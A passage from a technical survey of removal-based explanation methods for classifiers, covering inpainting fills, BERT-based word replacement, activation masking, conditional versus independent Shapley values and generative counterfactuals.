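The drop of 0.06 means that the exact pixels mattered little as long as something plausible replaced them, but the classifier may still rely on wheels. If all three fills contain a piece of wheel, the test never removed the wheel. If they contain a piece of hedge, the classifier evidently doesn't need that part of the wheel, though perhaps only because another wheel is still visible. The user therefore has to look at the fills as well as the scores. The average score is also imprecise because it comes from only three fills. Their outputs have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the average has a standard error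 of about 0.02, which is a large fraction of 0.06.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), a classifier recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391. When an inpainter filled the same square instead, the probability was 0.840, slightly higher than for the original image. The inpainter had completed the car, so the result does not show how the classifier would treat a car with that part missing.

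### Prediction difference analysis

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure for images, building on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The 2008 method estimates what a classifier would output if one feature were unknown. Few classifiers accept "unknown" as a value, and retraining a deep network once for every pixel is impractical, so the method averages the output over the values that the feature could take, drawing them as if the feature were independent of all the others. This assumption is poor for photographs, where a pixel surrounded by blue sky is almost certainly blue.

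Zintgraf and colleagues instead generated the replacement based on the surrounding pixels. Their program takes a 10 × 10 pixel square inside a 14 × 14 one and samples the inner square from a normal distribution conditioned on the ring around it. It averages the classifier's output over 10 samples, then moves the square and repeats. Each pixel's final score is the average over all the squares that covered it.

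They called their method prediction difference analysis, and they scored each region $r$ by its weight of evidence, the change in the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{WE}_r = \log_2\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} - \log_2\frac{p(c\mid x_{-r})}{1-p(c\mid x_{-r})}$$

For the tractor, the original odds are 0.90/0.10 = 9. The grey patch lowers them to 0.43 and the generated fills to about 5.4, so the weights of evidence are 4.4 and 0.7. Each unit means the odds have halved. This scale is more sensitive than a plain difference when the classifier is nearly certain. For example, a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is a difference of only 0.009, but it cuts the odds tenfold.

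A negative score means that removing the region made the class more likely. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face had positive scores for "cockatoo", while parts of its body had negative scores. Zintgraf and colleagues think the white body was evidence for the classifier's second choice, a white wolf.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps made using conditional samples with maps made using patches from the same position in other photographs. The maps from conditional samples were more concentrated on the object and had lower scores for pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, though the paper shows this only with example pictures. They expected better generative models to lower the scores of predictable pixels even further, which is an advantage only if such pixels should have low scores.

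The method was slow, taking 20 to 70 minutes per image depending on the network. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 46,225 positions for a 10 × 10 square, and ten samples at each position require over 460,000 runs of the classifier.

### Learning which pixels to fill

Testing one square at a time misses evidence that appears twice. If a classifier can recognise a dog from either eye alone, filling in one eye barely changes its output, so both eyes get scores near zero. FIDO, the method of Chang and colleagues, can fill in both eyes at once because it searches over regions of any shape, including disconnected ones.

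FIDO uses a mask $z$ with one entry per pixel, 1 to keep the pixel and 0 to drop it. An inpainter generates $\hat{x}$ from the kept pixels, and the classifier's input is

$$\phi(x,z) = z\odot x + (1-z)\odot\hat{x}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Trying every mask is impossible, so FIDO learns a probability $\theta_u$ of keeping each pixel $u$. All the probabilities start at 0.5. In each round, the program draws a batch of random masks, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. A smooth approximation stands in for the on-off choice, which has no gradient. After 300 rounds, or about a minute on one GPU, the learned probabilities serve as the attribution map.

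The program can pursue either of two objectives. Write $s$ for the log-odds of the class and $\lambda$ for the price of each pixel. To find the smallest region whose removal destroys the decision, it minimises

$$L_{\text{destroy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\theta}\big[\,s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda\|1-z\|_1\big]$$

and to find the smallest region that suffices for the decision, it minimises

$$L_{\text{suffice}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\theta}\big[-s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

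The first penalty counts the dropped pixels and the second counts the kept ones. (The published formulas swap these penalties, which conflicts with the paper's definition of the mask.) With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value used in most of the experiments, keeping another 1,000 pixels improves the objective only if they raise the log-odds by more than 1.

Chang and colleagues preferred the second objective. Maps from the first had more stray spots, especially with a crude fill. It is harder to raise the probability of one particular class by accident than to lower it, because raising the probability of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes can lower it. Adversarial attacks exploit these many ways to lower a class's probability.

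They evaluated the maps with the saliency metric, which crops the image to the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarges the crop and classifies it. If the box covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the crop gets a class probability $p$, the metric is $\log\max(a, 0.05) - \log p$. A crop of a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.5 scores log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. They also measured how often the box failed to match one that people had drawn around the object. Lower is better for both:

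| Map | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| FIDO, blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| FIDO, VAE | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| FIDO, GAN inpainter | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.433 | 41.9% |
| Fixed box in the centre | 0.414 | 46.9% |

With the GAN inpainter, FIDO scored best on the saliency metric of all the methods tested, but it located objects worse than a fixed box that ignores the image. These results are compatible because a bird's head may be enough for the classifier to decide, and a box around the head poorly matches a box around the whole bird. Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that boxes drawn by people are a poor standard for this kind of map.

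In another test, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with fills from the same GAN, and FIDO with that GAN needed the fewest pixels to lower the score. Using the same GAN as the test may have helped FIDO, but FIDO with VAE fills also beat the versions with blur and noise, so the shared GAN can't be the whole explanation. The search method also mattered. When they put the GAN into an older method by Fong and Vedaldi, which learns a mask of values between 0 and 1, the resulting maps changed drastically with the threshold for calling a pixel masked.

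### An inpainter inside three older methods

FIDO changed the fill and the search together. To isolate the effect of the fill, Agarwal and Nguyen put an inpainter called DeepFill into existing methods and left the rest alone. One slides a grey patch across the image. Another is LIME, which for images greys out random sets of superpixels and uses the coefficients of its fitted linear model as their scores. The third was a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's method, which grows a blurred region until the class probability falls to chance. These are the results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with the original fill first and the inpainter second. Lower is better throughout:

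| Method | Localisation error | Deletion score | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% → 39.0% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.377 → 0.312 |
| LIME | 28.1% → 26.6% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.119 → 0.116 |
| Growing region | 24.4% → 24.0% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.089 → 0.054 |

Every number improved, but several of the gains were slight. The sliding patch with an inpainter had a localisation error barely below the 39.7% obtained by drawing a box around the entire photograph, which requires no map. LIME's saliency metric hardly changed. In preliminary tests, the inpainter didn't help Fong and Vedaldi's original method. Simplifying that method reduced its localisation error from 29.4% to 24.4%, and adding the inpainter reduced it by only another 0.4 points.

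The inpainter made a clearer difference to LIME's stability. The similarity (SSIM) between maps made with different random seeds rose from 0.55 to 0.65 with 50 superpixels, and from 0.16 to 0.37 with 150. Greying out made the maps less stable because the classifier put about a fifth of the greyed-out images, whatever they originally showed, into just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood. If nearly every altered image gets a probability near zero for the original class, the linear model has little to learn from. Plain LIME was still more stable on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

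Agarwal and Nguyen disagreed with Chang and colleagues about which objective to use. Finding a sufficient region means keeping the object and generating everything around it, but DeepFill was trained to fill holes from their surroundings. When they gave it only a bird, it put feathers and beaks in the background. They therefore looked for the smallest region whose removal destroys the decision, and their method, which grows a region, scored better than FIDO on all three measures. The two methods also search differently, so this result doesn't show which objective is better. A user whose inpainter generates good backgrounds could reasonably choose either.

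### Objects that come back

A strong inpainter can rebuild an object it was meant to remove, using the thin rim that segmentation programs often leave outside the mask. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) show this in *Inpainting Insights* with a photograph of rose hips. They masked a region containing three hips, and LaMa, a newer inpainter than DeepFill, redrew them from the traces at the edge. The region would then get a score near zero even if the classifier relied on it entirely.

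To fix this, they expanded each mask by a few pixels to cover the rim, and LaMa then filled the hole with background. They built this into a version of LIME called LILI and tested expansions of 0, 3, 5 and 8 pixels on 100 ImageNet photographs. The average saliency metric was −1.77 without expansion, −1.82 with 3 pixels and −1.69 with 8, compared with −1.63 for plain LIME. Scores for individual photographs varied by more than 1, so these differences are weak evidence for preferring one width. A wide margin also removes parts of neighbouring regions and attributes their effect to the wrong region.

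Lindl and colleagues also measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. LaMa's images scored 6.7, plain LIME's patches of flat colour 30.5 and DeepFill's images 56.5, so by this measure the older inpainter, DeepFill, produced less realistic images than using no inpainter. But an inpainter that restored every masked object perfectly would score very well and be useless for removing objects. A better check is to mask objects deliberately and see whether the classifier still finds them. When Agarwal and Nguyen did this with 1,000 bird photographs, the classifier still named the right species in 26.4% of the images with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out and 8.9% with it inpainted.

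The 2026 results on stability contradict the earlier ones. Over ten runs per photograph, plain LIME ranked its top ten superpixels most consistently, with an agreement of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for LILI and 0.72 for LIME with DeepFill. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation because a superpixel's fill depends on which other superpixels are missing, and because expanded masks overlap. The two studies also used different replacement colours for plain LIME and different measures of agreement. Whether inpainting makes LIME more stable probably depends on such details, so it makes sense to run it with several seeds.

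### Seals, boats and ice

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues applied filling to whole objects to study a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. A segmentation model outlined each detected seal, and Stable Diffusion replaced it with ice or water. The detector then found nothing in 36 of 44 images. The average confidence of its top detection fell from 0.70 to 0.11, counting images without a detection as zero.

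The researchers conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals. Removing the seals can't establish this on its own, because it also removes their colour, texture and shadow. But the removal results make it unlikely that the detector relies mainly on the surrounding ice. Pasting the original seals onto 15 kinds of generated background supports this, because the detector missed them in only 6.4% of 660 images. Some of those backgrounds were offices and city streets, so this test was far from realistic.

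Replacing seals with boats was the most informative edit. Stable Diffusion produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 images, and the detector labelled 10 of those boats as seals. A heatmap of a seal would not have revealed this confusion. The researchers can add photographs of boats to the training data.

### Choosing the settings

The size of the removed region involves a trade-off. Zintgraf and colleagues found that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect but produced a map that was hard to read, while removing very large squares produced a blurry one. Small holes are also a problem with a strong inpainter, because the surroundings nearly determine what it fills in. A mask over a whole object lets the inpainter remove the object, but can't show which part of it mattered.

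Zintgraf and colleagues found no significant change beyond 10 samples per region, though their fills were simple textures. DeepFill produces only one fill for each mask, so results can't be averaged over several fills. LIME partly compensates by using 1,000 random masks. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used one fill per edit with a fixed random seed, which is risky. In one of their examples, two edits looked almost the same, but one produced no detection and the other a false seal detection with a confidence of 0.45. Generating several fills per edit would show how much of a drop in the model's score is due to chance.

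No inpainter is best for every job. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa for its balance of quality and speed, but it often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills on the seal photographs. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues compared four models by eye and chose Stable Diffusion. A user can compare models the same way on a few dozen masks from their own task, checking for removed objects that reappear and for new objects in the fill.

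Computing time often determines which fill method is practical. On one GPU, Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds per explanation for plain LIME, 8.7 with DeepFill and 12.1 with LaMa. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a figure of five days for Stable Diffusion to generate 50,000 images, or about 8.6 seconds each. At that rate, LIME's 1,000 images would take 2.4 hours. Newer diffusion models are faster, but the slow ones are better suited to a few carefully chosen edits than to a complete attribution map.

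### Filling in words

The same idea works for text, where a language model can suggest replacements for a missing word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT, which was trained partly to predict masked words. The method averages the classifier's output over BERT's suggestions, weighting each by its probability. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) proposes a similar method.

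Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a blank token lowered this to 0.890, so the comma appeared to contribute to the positive rating. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. On their test, which replaces the top-ranked words with other words from BERT, their method performed better than using blank tokens.

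Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, showed that this test favours methods that also use BERT. When they deleted the top-ranked words instead, the order of the methods reversed, and leaving out one word at a time gave the best scores. They then removed the top-ranked words from all the data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy should fall furthest when the ranking has found the most useful words. With 10% of the words removed, it fell to 74.6% for the leave-one-out ranking and 76.2% for the BERT ranking. With 20% or 30% removed, there was no significant difference.

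The BERT method also has a flaw in its arithmetic. Let $q$ be the probability that the language model suggests the original word, $f(x)$ the classifier's output for the original sentence and $\bar{f}$ its average output for the other suggestions. The measured drop is then

$$f(x) - \big[q f(x) + (1-q)\bar{f}\,\big] = (1-q)\big(f(x)-\bar{f}\,\big)$$

which can't exceed $1-q$. In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the word's drop is at most 0.0003, whatever the classifier does with it. Pham and colleagues gave the classifier random weights, and the word's score stayed near zero. This is the text version of the rose hips that came back.

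Deleting a single word lowers the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. LIME deletes about half the words at a time, which lowers accuracy by 16 to 26 points, so filling the gaps with a language model could help more. Using BERT to fill LIME's gaps gave slightly but consistently better results on the retraining tests. It didn't improve agreement with the words that people had marked as important.

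In a recent version, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a large language model fills the gaps and leaves all the other words unchanged. Each explanation uses only 20 altered sentences, half meant to preserve the predicted label and half meant to change it. On 150 sentences from three datasets, its scores matched human markings better than those of plain LIME or IG. On film reviews, it ranked a word that people had marked above an unmarked one 68% of the time, compared with 67% for IG. On ungrammatical sentences, it did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

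Those numbers measure agreement with people, which the method achieves in an unusual way. It is more likely to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and it instructs the language model to change the label. The explanation can therefore reflect which words the language model treats as important. Mihaila and colleagues tested only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly, where the classifier's reasons are most likely to match human ones.

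### Switching off activations instead

*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) avoids choosing a fill by hiding the region inside the network. The paper's program, ConvAD, leaves the image unchanged and sets the activations that come from the masked region to zero. Each value in a convolutional layer depends on a small window of the previous layer. ConvAD computes the fraction $\Phi$ of that window that is visible and keeps the value only if $\Phi$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It then uses the pattern of kept and zeroed positions as the mask for the next layer.

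For a 3 × 3 window with three visible positions, $\Phi$ is ⅓. With $\tau = 0$, as in all the experiments, the value is kept, and some information from the hidden pixels leaks through. Raising $\tau$ to 0.5 would stop this leak but also discard what the three visible positions contributed.

Chanchal and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that suffices for a decision, much like FIDO's second objective. With constant-colour fills, for example, the "sufficient" pixels in a photograph of an ibex contained no part of the animal, while ConvAD's included some of it. They also pasted each set of pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds and checked whether the classifier still named the same class. In most cases across three networks and three datasets, ConvAD's sets kept their class more often than those from constant fills. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, only about 20% of the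 strictest sets kept their class.

ConvAD needs no generative model, so it can't bring back the object being removed. Chanchal and colleagues point out that an inpainter adds a second black box to the explanation. However, they compared ConvAD only with constant fills and an earlier masking method, so whether it outperforms a good inpainter is unknown. A block of zeros in a hidden layer is also a fill. Zeros are common after a ReLU, but a block of them across every channel is probably rare in ordinary photographs, and the later layers may respond to it erratically.

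The two approaches also estimate different things. In the tractor example, ConvAD estimates the network's output when it gets no information from the patch, while inpainting estimates the output when the patch contains something else that would fit. ConvAD currently works only on convolutional networks and requires access to their internal layers. Inpainting works with any image classifier that a user can run.

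## Whether a realistic fill explains the classifier or the data

Every method that removes part of an input has to choose where the replacement comes from. Conditional replacement draws the missing features from values that fit the visible ones, as an inpainter does. Independent replacement ignores the visible features and copies the missing values from other inputs in the dataset. Write $x_S$ for the visible features and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the rest. The classifier's average output is then one of these:

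$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional and independent replacement are equal when the features are independent of each other, which is rare. Many papers call conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold", and independent replacement "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold".

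Independent replacement can produce impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person who has "never married" can receive the relationship "husband" from someone else's record. Conditional replacement avoids such combinations, but it can credit a feature that the classifier never uses. Researchers have debated this tradeoff mostly in connection with Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

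### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and $v(S)$ is what the set of features $S$ earns without the others. Features join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in $v$ when it joins. That change depends on who joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

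$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. With three features, for example, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ contains one of the other two features, and 1/3 when it contains both.

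The credits sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the classifier's output for this input and its average output. This is completeness, with the average output in place of the output at the baseline. Shapley's formula is the only one that is complete and linear, gives equal credit to players who add the same amount to every team, and gives nothing to players who never add anything. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the proof of this uniqueness takes $v$ as given. Both kinds of replacement produce valid Shapley values, and the two sets of values can differ greatly.

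*shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, notes that SHAP's inventors defined $v$ with conditional replacement but computed it with independent replacement. TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, now also uses independent replacement by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

### Two features that are always equal

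*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of the difference. Two features are either both 0 or both 1, with probability ½ each. The classifier outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Its output for the input (1, 1) is 1 and its average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide between the features.

| Visible features | $v$ with independent replacement | $v$ with conditional replacement |
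|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when $x_2$ is visible and $x_1$ is missing. Independent replacement then sets $x_1$ to 0 half the time, while conditional replacement always sets it to 1 because $x_2$ is 1.

There are two possible orders, each with weight ½. With independent replacement, the credits are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

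and with conditional replacement they are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25$$

So $x_2$ gets half the credit even though the classifier never uses it.

Removing one feature at a time leads to a different error. If $x_1$ is missing and $x_2$ is visible, a conditional fill restores the 1 and the output doesn't drop, so the only feature the classifier uses gets a score of zero. Removing $x_2$ alone also produces no drop, which is correct. In general, removing a single region can't give credit to an unused region, because every other pixel stays the same. Unused features get credit only when a method removes several at once, as SHAP, LIME and FIDO do.

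The same thing can happen with photographs. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their heads. If only the tail is visible, a good inpainter may draw a whole dog around it, and the classifier will recognise the new head. The explanation then marks the tail as important, even though the classifier responded only to the head that the inpainter drew.

### The case for conditional replacement

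*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that an explanation should depend only on how a classifier treats realistic inputs. In the example above, a classifier that outputs $x_2$ would give the same outputs as one that outputs $x_1$ on all the data. Conditional replacement gives both classifiers the same explanation, while independent replacement gives them opposite ones only because they differ on inputs that never occur.

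They also tested both kinds of replacement on artificial data with 20 features. In an ordinary data point, all 20 values are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five values are close to 0 and the rest are close to 1, or the reverse. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the first five features the most credit. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. With conditional replacement, far fewer failed.

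Independent replacement did badly because it created its own outliers. Combining some values from a point near 0 with others from a point near 1 produces an outlier even if both points are ordinary. Conditional replacement had an advantage it could not have with real data, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their artificial data and could draw perfect fills.

A second experiment used a network trained to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The network was then trained further to reduce its response to the recorded sex. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its independent credit for sex was zero. The conditional credits were similar for both networks.

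The zero correctly shows that changing the entry for sex no longer affects the output. But other entries, such as "husband", still reveal a person's sex, so the zero is not evidence of fairness. The conditional credit is also ambiguous, because it could be positive even for a network that used only working hours, if men in the data worked longer.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, show how much the two kinds of credit can differ in practice. They studied a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, which they sorted into 12 groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most under conditional replacement lowered it the most under independent replacement.

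### The case for independent replacement

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on causation. A classifier's inputs cause its output, whatever the relations between the real quantities that they describe. Anyone can enter $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ into the program, even if no such case exists in the world. To measure the effect of some inputs, one should set them and leave the others as they usually are:

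$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = v_{\text{ind}}(S)$$

The symbol $do$ means setting a value rather than observing it. Observing that $x_2$ is 1 also changes what we expect $x_1$ to be, so conditional replacement mixes the effect of $x_1$ into the credit for $x_2$.

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if a developer leaves a sensitive feature out of a model, conditional replacement may still give that feature a large credit, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The linear model they trained to predict diabetes progression used only three of the ten available features, but conditional replacement still gave credit to the other seven.

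They also found a problem with sparse data. If no other patient in the data shares any exact value with the patient being explained, then revealing any one feature identifies that patient. The first feature revealed gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same average credit. A tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to cause this. The problem comes from looking for exact matches. A generative model avoids it by learning from similar patients, but even a perfect one would still give credit to features the classifier doesn't use, as the two-feature example shows.

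Both sides have run experiments, but each judged the methods by its own definition of the true credit, so the results show that the definitions differ without showing which is better. In a test with ten features, Aas and colleagues took the exact conditional credits as the truth and found an average error of 1.182 for independent replacement and 0.199 for their best conditional method. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took the true credit to be each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. Independent replacement came closer, but for a linear model it computes exactly that product.

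### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each kind of replacement suits a different purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by the Shapley values from each kind of replacement, and reset up to ten features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. The mathematics of linear models nearly guaranteed this result, but the practical point holds, because changing a feature that the model ignores does not change its decision.

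A biologist usually cares more about the disease than about the model. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional replacement found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to those the Lasso had dropped. However, independent replacement did about as well with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

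Frye and colleagues provide further evidence that conditional credits describe the data. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from people's use of ten other drugs, and then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. Shapley values based on the accuracy of these forests agreed with the average conditional credits for the original one. There is also a mathematical reason. If a classifier outputs the true probability of class $y$ for every input, then

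$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

and the classifier no longer appears in the formula.

Still, independent replacement isn't always safe for studying a model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that both methods, which test classifiers on unrealistic inputs, can make classifiers whose decisions depend only on race or gender look innocuous. This is more serious than the zero credit in the census experiment, because here the explanation is wrong about which features determine decisions on real people.

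Researchers have proposed compromises that resist this kind of manipulation. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) defines a $v$ that depends on both the model's output and the probability of the input. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses independent replacement but excludes unrealistic combinations. In the two-feature example, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic, so excluding the rest again gives the conditional credits of 0.25 each. When two features are perfectly correlated, no realistic input can reveal which one the classifier uses.

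Grouping correlated features can help more. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group, its total credit is 0.5 with either kind of replacement. More generally, both kinds of replacement give the same credits when each group counts as a single player and the groups are independent. However, grouping hides which feature within a group mattered.

### Estimating conditional credits

Conditional Shapley values require a fill for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. Frye and colleagues estimated these values in two ways. They trained a VAE to generate the missing features, and they trained a surrogate, a network that predicts the classifier's output directly from the visible features. The surrogate works because $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the prediction from those features with the smallest mean squared error. On handwritten digits, the error was 0.0448 for independent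 replacement, 0.0257 for the VAE and 0.0121 for the surrogate. However, unlike the surrogate, the VAE can be reused for any classifier on the same data and produces fills that a person can inspect.

Foundation models for tables can remove the need for retraining. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used TabPFN, which was trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. Given a table of examples, it makes predictions for new rows without further training. On data about abalone, a shellfish, its error was 3.3% lower than that of the best earlier method, a VAE, and it took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, though on different hardware.

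TabPFN did worse on models whose output changes in jumps. For a random forest that predicts wine quality, TabPFN's lowest error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for the best method and 0.145 for independent replacement. Its error was therefore much closer to that of independent replacement, which ignores the correlations between features, although Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse than the best method in cases where it isn't the best. They recommend estimating with a model of the same kind as the one being explained.

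*ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a foundation model that estimates Shapley values without access to the classifier. It can't distinguish classifiers that agree on the available data, so it is poorly suited to auditing. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, existing packages also don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for conditional credits.

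### Choosing by purpose

Independent replacement is the better default for debugging a classifier or advising someone on how to change its decision, because it gives no credit to features that the classifier ignores. Checking some of the combined inputs is still useful, since the credits may be meaningless if those inputs are absurd. Conditional replacement is better for studying the data, such as searching retinal photographs for a sign of disease that doctors have missed, because it gives credit to every feature that carries the information.

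An audit for bias needs both conditional and independent credit. A high conditional credit for sex is a reason to look for features that stand in for it, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses the recorded sex. A low independent credit isn't enough to show that the classifier is unbiased, especially if its developer has a reason to hide something. The auditor should also compare decisions on real people who differ in sex but are otherwise similar.

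## Generating a version of the input that the classifier puts in another class

Filling a region shows whether the classifier needs what was there, but not what the image would have to look like for the classifier to choose another class. A counterfactual image shows that, and most methods for making one start from an objective that Wachter and colleagues set out in 2017:

$$\min_{x'}\; r(x, x') + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x'), y'\big)$$

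Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered version, and $y'$ is the target class. The distance $r$ keeps the two images close, the loss $\ell$ is large when the classifier gives $y'$ a low probability, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between $r$ and $\ell$.

Optimizing this objective over raw pixels leads to an adversarial example, an image whose changes are too faint to see. Suppose $r$ is the sum of the squared changes. Changing one pixel value by 0.1 adds 0.01 to $r$, while changing 100 values by 0.001 each adds only 0.0001, so the objective favours tiny changes spread over the whole image. Together, these changes can have a large effect on the classifier's output. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and affects the log-odds of the target class with an average slope of 0.01. Moving every value in the helpful direction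 by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, then raises the log-odds by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9, which is enough to raise a probability of 5% to 95%.

Penalising the number of changed pixels isn't a good solution, because it rules out simple changes to the whole scene, such as dimmer light. According to Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Wachter's group conceded that adversarial examples are also counterfactuals, but argued that they rely on a poor measure of distance and lie outside the set of possible inputs. A generative model helps with the second issue by restricting the search to images it can produce. This only partly solves the problem, because researchers have also found adversarial examples among realistic images.

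### Translating the image with a GAN

The retinal study used image-to-image translation, with one generator $G$ that turns images $x$ of one class into images of the other, and a second, $F$, that turns images $y$ of the other class back. The cycle-consistency loss is the penalty on imperfect round trips:

$$L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1$$

Training doesn't require matched pairs, which is especially useful in medicine, where hospitals rarely have a healthy and a diseased scan of the same patient. But the training doesn't involve a classifier. To explain one, a developer can add a loss that penalises translations that the classifier doesn't put in the target class, or run the classifier on the finished translations, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues did.

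The generator usually needs new training for each new pair of classes, and it can learn one crude change and apply it to every input. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) tested a translation method called GANterfactual on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. Its counterfactuals were much more alike than the original images were. Most of the brain scans changed class, but every brain scan's counterfactual was further from its original, in pixel distance, than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset are from each other. The researchers used the method's default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results.

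### Searching a latent space

A latent search starts by encoding the image as a code $z$. The generator $g$ decodes the code, the classifier processes the decoded image, and the program adjusts the code to reduce the loss:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(g(z)), y'\big)$$

It repeats this, with a small step size $\eta$, until the classifier predicts the target class. REVISE, an early version from 2019, searches the latent space of a VAE and keeps the distance penalty from Wachter's objective. Some later versions drop the penalty. The same generator can be used with any differentiable classifier for the same kind of image, so it doesn't need to be retrained for a new classifier.

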